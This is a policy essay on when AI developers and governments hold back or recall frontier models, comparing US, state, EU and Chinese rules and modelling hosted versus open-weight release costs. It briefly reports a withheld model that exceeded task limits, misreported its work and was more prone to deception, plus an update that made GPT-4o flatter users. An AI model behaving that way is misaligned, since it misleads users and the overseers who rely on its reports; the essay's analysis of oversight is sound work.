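In late September 2026, on the eve of its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the limits of a task and on telling users what work it had done. It had also been more prone to deception than earlier models in testing.

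Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response to the decision. But OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept much of what it had paid for. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. The owner of the Derrybrien wind farm could not similarly reuse its turbines' foundations.

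A developer can also publicly commit to releasing a model before it has finished assessing it. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on the first GPT-6 Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios. It was still assessing Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI may have had good reason to expect its safeguards to be enough, but the promise would have made it more embarrassing to decide against release.

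Stopping before training avoids most of the problems of withdrawing or changing a released model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

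Even at that stage, a company may have bought the means to train a model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Anthropic can use those computers for any model, so the commitment gives it little reason to rescue a particular one, but a strong reason to keep training and selling models.

### Users, contracts and rivals

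Once an AI model is released, more people stand to lose something if it is withdrawn or changed. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check how deeply they had built AI models into their tools and how they would keep operating without them. Business customers of ChatGPT can keep some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Such transition periods make a planned retirement less disruptive, but they would keep a dangerous model in use for longer.

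Revenue creates a second pressure. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week across all its products. Suspending Fable 5 put only part of that at risk, because customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that similar government action could cause "significant reputational harm", whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

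Competition strengthens both pressures. A builder who leaves a site empty for six months usually still has the site, but an AI company that withdraws its best model for that long may lose customers to a competitor and find that the model is out of date. This risk also affects the decision before release, as the reaction to GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Losing customers hurts the company more than society, because customers who switch still get a model, so a regulator who counts everyone's gains should give the loss less weight than the company does. But if the rival's model is more dangerous, the regulator should count that against withdrawal.

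### A hosted and an open-weight release compared

Invented figures can illustrate how the two-threshold reasoning from the factory example applies to an AI model. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and a successor replaces it after six months. Until then, its benefits to everyone combined exceed those of the previous model by $150 million a month, or $900 million in total.

If the model is hosted, withdrawing it costs customers and the company another $30 million in disruption. If its weights are open, the developer can only take down the official copy, which costs $10 million. We assume that taking it down ends 40% of the useful activity, because law-abiding users tend to follow the developer, but only 10% of the harm, because people who want to misuse the model keep their copies.

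The table gives the expected harm, in millions of dollars, above which a careful reviewer should stop the project or withdraw the model.

| Stage | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 400 |
| Trained but not released | 900 | 900 |
| Just released | 930 | 3,700 |

For the hosted model, nearly all of the increase comes from training and only $30 million from release. Taking down the open weights forfeits $360 million of benefits and costs $10 million, but prevents only a tenth of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than $3.7 billion.

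The difference also affects how long to test. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of having a flaw that would cause $2 billion of harm a month, and otherwise does no harm. A month of testing would certainly find the flaw, but everyone would lose a month of benefits. Leaving out the training cost, testing first is worth 0.95 × $750 million, or about $713 million, for either kind of model.

Releasing the hosted model at once, and withdrawing it after a month if it proves flawed, is worth about $761 million, which is more than testing first is worth. Releasing the open-weight model at once is worth only about $335 million, even if the developer takes down the official copy after a month, so the developer should wait for the test before releasing that model.

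The result for the hosted model depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices the flaw and acts. If that took two months, releasing at once would be worth about $669 million, and testing first would be better. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. An attacker who learned from it how to exploit a piece of software still knows how, whether the model ran on the developer's servers or on the attacker's own machine.

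OpenAI explained its 2025 delay of an open-weight model by saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", AiNews reported. The record of takedowns supports this. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the site had been hosting more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

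An irreversible release may do little harm. Many open-weight models can do little that older ones cannot, so their expected harm is far below any threshold in the table. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers to run, which limits who can misuse them. Open release may also bring larger benefits than the example assumes, because researchers can study the model and users do not depend on one company to keep it available.

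### Why a model may be easier to correct than a building

A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, whereas a building stays as it is unless somebody pays to alter it. Within hours of deciding to reduce its model's flattery, OpenAI did so by rewriting the model's instructions, and it replaced the model two days later. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 in less than three weeks. By comparison, the Corps of Engineers took almost six years to attach new safety conditions to the Dakota Access Pipeline.

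Developers also retire models quickly. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, about four months after releasing them. If a regulator is too lenient with one model, the mistake may last only until the next version, and the developer can use what it learned to design better safeguards for that version. This is a good argument for accepting a less complete review before release for hosted models whose harms are gradual and visible.

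Retiring a model works less well if the next version has the same problem. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because people had moved to newer models, some of which it had deliberately made more like the old one, but those people then depended on the newer models instead. A company that retires a model every four months may never face a difficult removal, while its customers rely more and more on having a model at least as capable as the last one.

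The withdrawals described here that caused little disruption all relied on a fallback. ChatGPT users got the earlier version of GPT-4o, people in Malaysia could use other chatbots, and Anthropic's customers had Opus 4.8. If a late test found a danger that every recent model shared, the fallback would be dangerous too, and regulators would have to take away a whole level of capability that businesses had built their work around. That would be much closer to closing the pipeline than to reversing an update. Anthropic hinted at this when it objected that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government used it across the industry.

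A quick fix also depends on someone wanting to make it. OpenAI launched the update that made GPT-4o flatter people despite some of its testers' doubts, then acted because users saw the problem within days. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 bypass minor and changed its safeguards only after the order. A flaw that users enjoy or never see might produce no complaints, and a developer that disagrees with a late finding can leave the model as it is unless someone else can force it to act. Fixes can also fail, as the GPT-4o update did even though it was meant as an improvement.

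## Who can hold back or recall an AI model

When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it used an export law because it had no law written for recalling AI models. Other governments have such rules, and developers have their own policies. Five questions help compare them: who decides on a release, whether the release must wait for the decision, whether the decision-maker can refuse, what penalty a developer faces for being late, and how the rule applies to models already on sale.

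### Thirty days of voluntary access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of those abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are above it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

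Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation.

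Reports differ on what comes after the 30 days. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes up to a month of vetting before public release. But under the text of the White House order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order the same way and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

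Suppose a developer plans to give a model to power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government could have it from 30 January. If the order counted the 30 days back from the public release instead, the government might not get the model until 2 March, a day after the power companies.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, longer than any outside testing period that developers and evaluators have disclosed. But this is a maximum, and the developer does not have to wait for the results. Because the order rules out mandatory licensing, an agency that found something alarming on the last day could only try to persuade the developer or use another law.

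Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that large developers met officials that week and agreed to the framework, but smaller ones were unhappy about the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether it followed the order's wording on the 30 days.

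The government also tests models under separate agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Officials can therefore examine models already on sale, but finding a danger in a model does not give them the power to remove it.

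### An export law used as a recall power

The order's ban on licensing applies only to the order itself. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use the models served.

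It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This reply is unconvincing, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as this kind of export, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it.

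A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, after a review of the security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so a court is less likely to settle the question. Export rules also exempt software that has already spread widely. That exemption would probably be strongest for an open-weight model, which nobody could recall even without the exemption.

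The two sides disagreed about the procedure as well as the danger. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, took a similar position.

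### Requests and promises

Officials can also influence testing without using any law. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appears to have complied, which would explain why the British institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

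The administration reportedly dropped the request within weeks (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Until then, a scheme meant to add US government testing had stopped British government testing.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had broken its promise, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

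A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It has told companies to report security incidents promptly and is building a system for those reports. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

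Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have begun reporting informally to a White House office, and this arrangement has raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Officials might press them to clear a friendly company's model quickly or to hold up a critic's model.

### State laws based on disclosure

California, New York and, more recently, Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model no later than its release. A delay like Google's three weeks in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be unlawful for a model the Act covers.

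Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But no official has to approve their models, and the Act gives no one the power to recall them.

The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty may still matter, because a company found to have broken its own safety policy could lose customers or face other lawsuits. The Act also lets a company change its policy, even to withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

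California and New York considered stricter rules. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and relies on disclosure and on reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

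### The European Union's power to recall

The EU's AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over models already on sale. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to release the model.

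The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which could exceed the profit from keeping many models on sale in Europe.

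A recall would work much better for a hosted model than for an open-weight one, whose copies the Commission could not retrieve.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A two-year grace period makes sense for a factory that takes years to rebuild, but it is long for AI models, which developers may retire within months. Developers will therefore retire many of the covered models before they have to comply. This does little harm if the successors meet the rules, although copies of old open-weight models will remain.

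The voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Developers that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, though in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

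In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or later. The agreement did not extend the deadlines for general-purpose models.

### Filing before release in China

China comes closest to prior approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials call this a filing, not a licence, but in practice a chatbot cannot open to the public until they accept it. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and limited it to invited users until 31 August, when it became one of the first chatbots to be approved.

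The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office examines the application before the national office does. A 2024 technical standard for the tests requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and another of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the second set. The standard also limits how often the model may refuse acceptable questions, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.

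The authorities can refuse a filing, or suspend a service that later breaks the rules. But the tests mainly cover issues such as political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. The filing duty applies to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally without filing. It is less clear how the duty applies to weights that anyone can download.

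China's system shows that a government can make developers wait without stopping the industry, since the regulator had accepted hundreds of services by 2025. It is weaker evidence that the same would be true if developers had to wait for difficult safety tests, because asking a chatbot a fixed list of questions is much quicker than finding out whether a model would deceive its developer.

### How companies can loosen their own rules

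In April 2025, OpenAI revised its release policy, the Preparedness Framework, to let the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

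The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model already explains how to break into a type of network, OpenAI prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. But the rival might withdraw its model a month later, and by then OpenAI would have released a second source of the same help. Critics also feared a race to the bottom, in which each company points to the others to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

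Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors continued. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

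Anthropic added regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he worried danger could now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

Since then Anthropic has held back Mythos Preview and delayed training its next model, so a company can still choose caution after giving up a commitment to it. But if it doesn't, outsiders now have fewer commitments to cite against it.

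### The rules compared

The table covers the main rules in force in December 2026, along with the companies' own policies.

| Rule | Who decides | Does release wait? | Can the answer be no? | Cost of being late | Models already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary scheme | The developer; the NSA decides which models qualify | Only if the developer agrees | No | None in the order | Not covered |
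| US export letter | Commerce Department | Not normally, since the letter can come after release | Yes, by refusing a licence | Loss of foreign customers, or of all customers if the developer can't tell them apart | Covered, as with Fable 5 |
| California | The developer | Only for the developer's own report | No | Up to $1 million per violation | New report needed only after a substantial change |
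| EU AI Act | The developer, then the Commission | No | Yes, after release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Until August 2027 to comply |
| China's filing rules | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for public services | Yes | The service cannot open, or may be suspended | No general exemption |
| Company policies | The company | If the policy requires it | Yes, though the company can change the policy | Set by the company | Set by the company |

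The voluntary American federal scheme lets officials see a model early but not refuse it. Federal export law lets them refuse it, although there is no regular process for doing so. A developer that ignores a warning during the 30 days therefore has reason to fear an export letter after release. That fear could make the voluntary scheme more effective, but the power to send such a letter depends on a legal theory that a court might reject.

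### Whether release should have to wait

The companies' own explanations support a binding wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competitors when they loosened their promises, and a rule that made every developer wait the same amount of time would weaken that excuse. It would also let officials learn of a problem before customers depended on the model.

An American rule could apply to any hosted model sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based, much as the EU's rules apply to foreign companies. But it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad. If American developers waited while equally dangerous weights were available elsewhere, they would lose customers and prevent little harm.

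If a successor replaces each model after six months, a 30-day delay also deprives the public of about a sixth of the benefit of having the newer one. That benefit includes better security. During the Fable 5 suspension, security leaders at companies including Nvidia and Adobe said the restrictions made it harder to find and fix software flaws before attackers used them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Letting defenders use a model while the public waits, as the executive order envisages, would preserve part of the benefit. A developer could also run its own tests at the same time as the government's, so a 30-day review need not delay release by 30 days.

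If developers had to wait for evaluations to finish, they could release models only as fast as evaluators could review them. Suppose evaluators can finish two models a month and developers submit three. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and the newest has to wait six months. The government could hire more evaluators or review only the most capable models, but it would still need a rule for reviews that run late. Approving those models automatically would reward developers for answering questions slowly, and could push evaluators to rush decisions, as researchers suspect happens at the FDA. If the models were refused instead, developers would be punished for delays they did not cause.

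Secrecy makes such a rule harder to judge. Officials have good reason to classify some tests, since publishing a list of hacking exercises would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But a developer can't plan for a threshold it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Officials could publish the procedure, the time limits and a summary of their reasons while keeping the test questions secret. A right of appeal to a court would offer some protection against favouritism, though appeals also take time.

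A rule could also require developers to wait for safety evaluations to finish without giving anyone the power to block a release. Officials would have to persuade the developer to act on the findings, as with environmental studies under NEPA. Such a rule would be easier to pass than a licensing law and would avoid giving one agency control over every release. It would do little about a developer that disagreed with the findings, unless publishing them embarrassed the developer into changing its mind.

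A binding wait could cover only some models. The case for one is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them, yet none of the government rules in the table requires a longer wait for them. A wait limited to open-weight models above a danger threshold would delay far fewer releases and need fewer evaluators than one covering every model. But it would fall mostly on developers who share their work freely, some of whom have less money for testing than the companies that sell access to hosted models.
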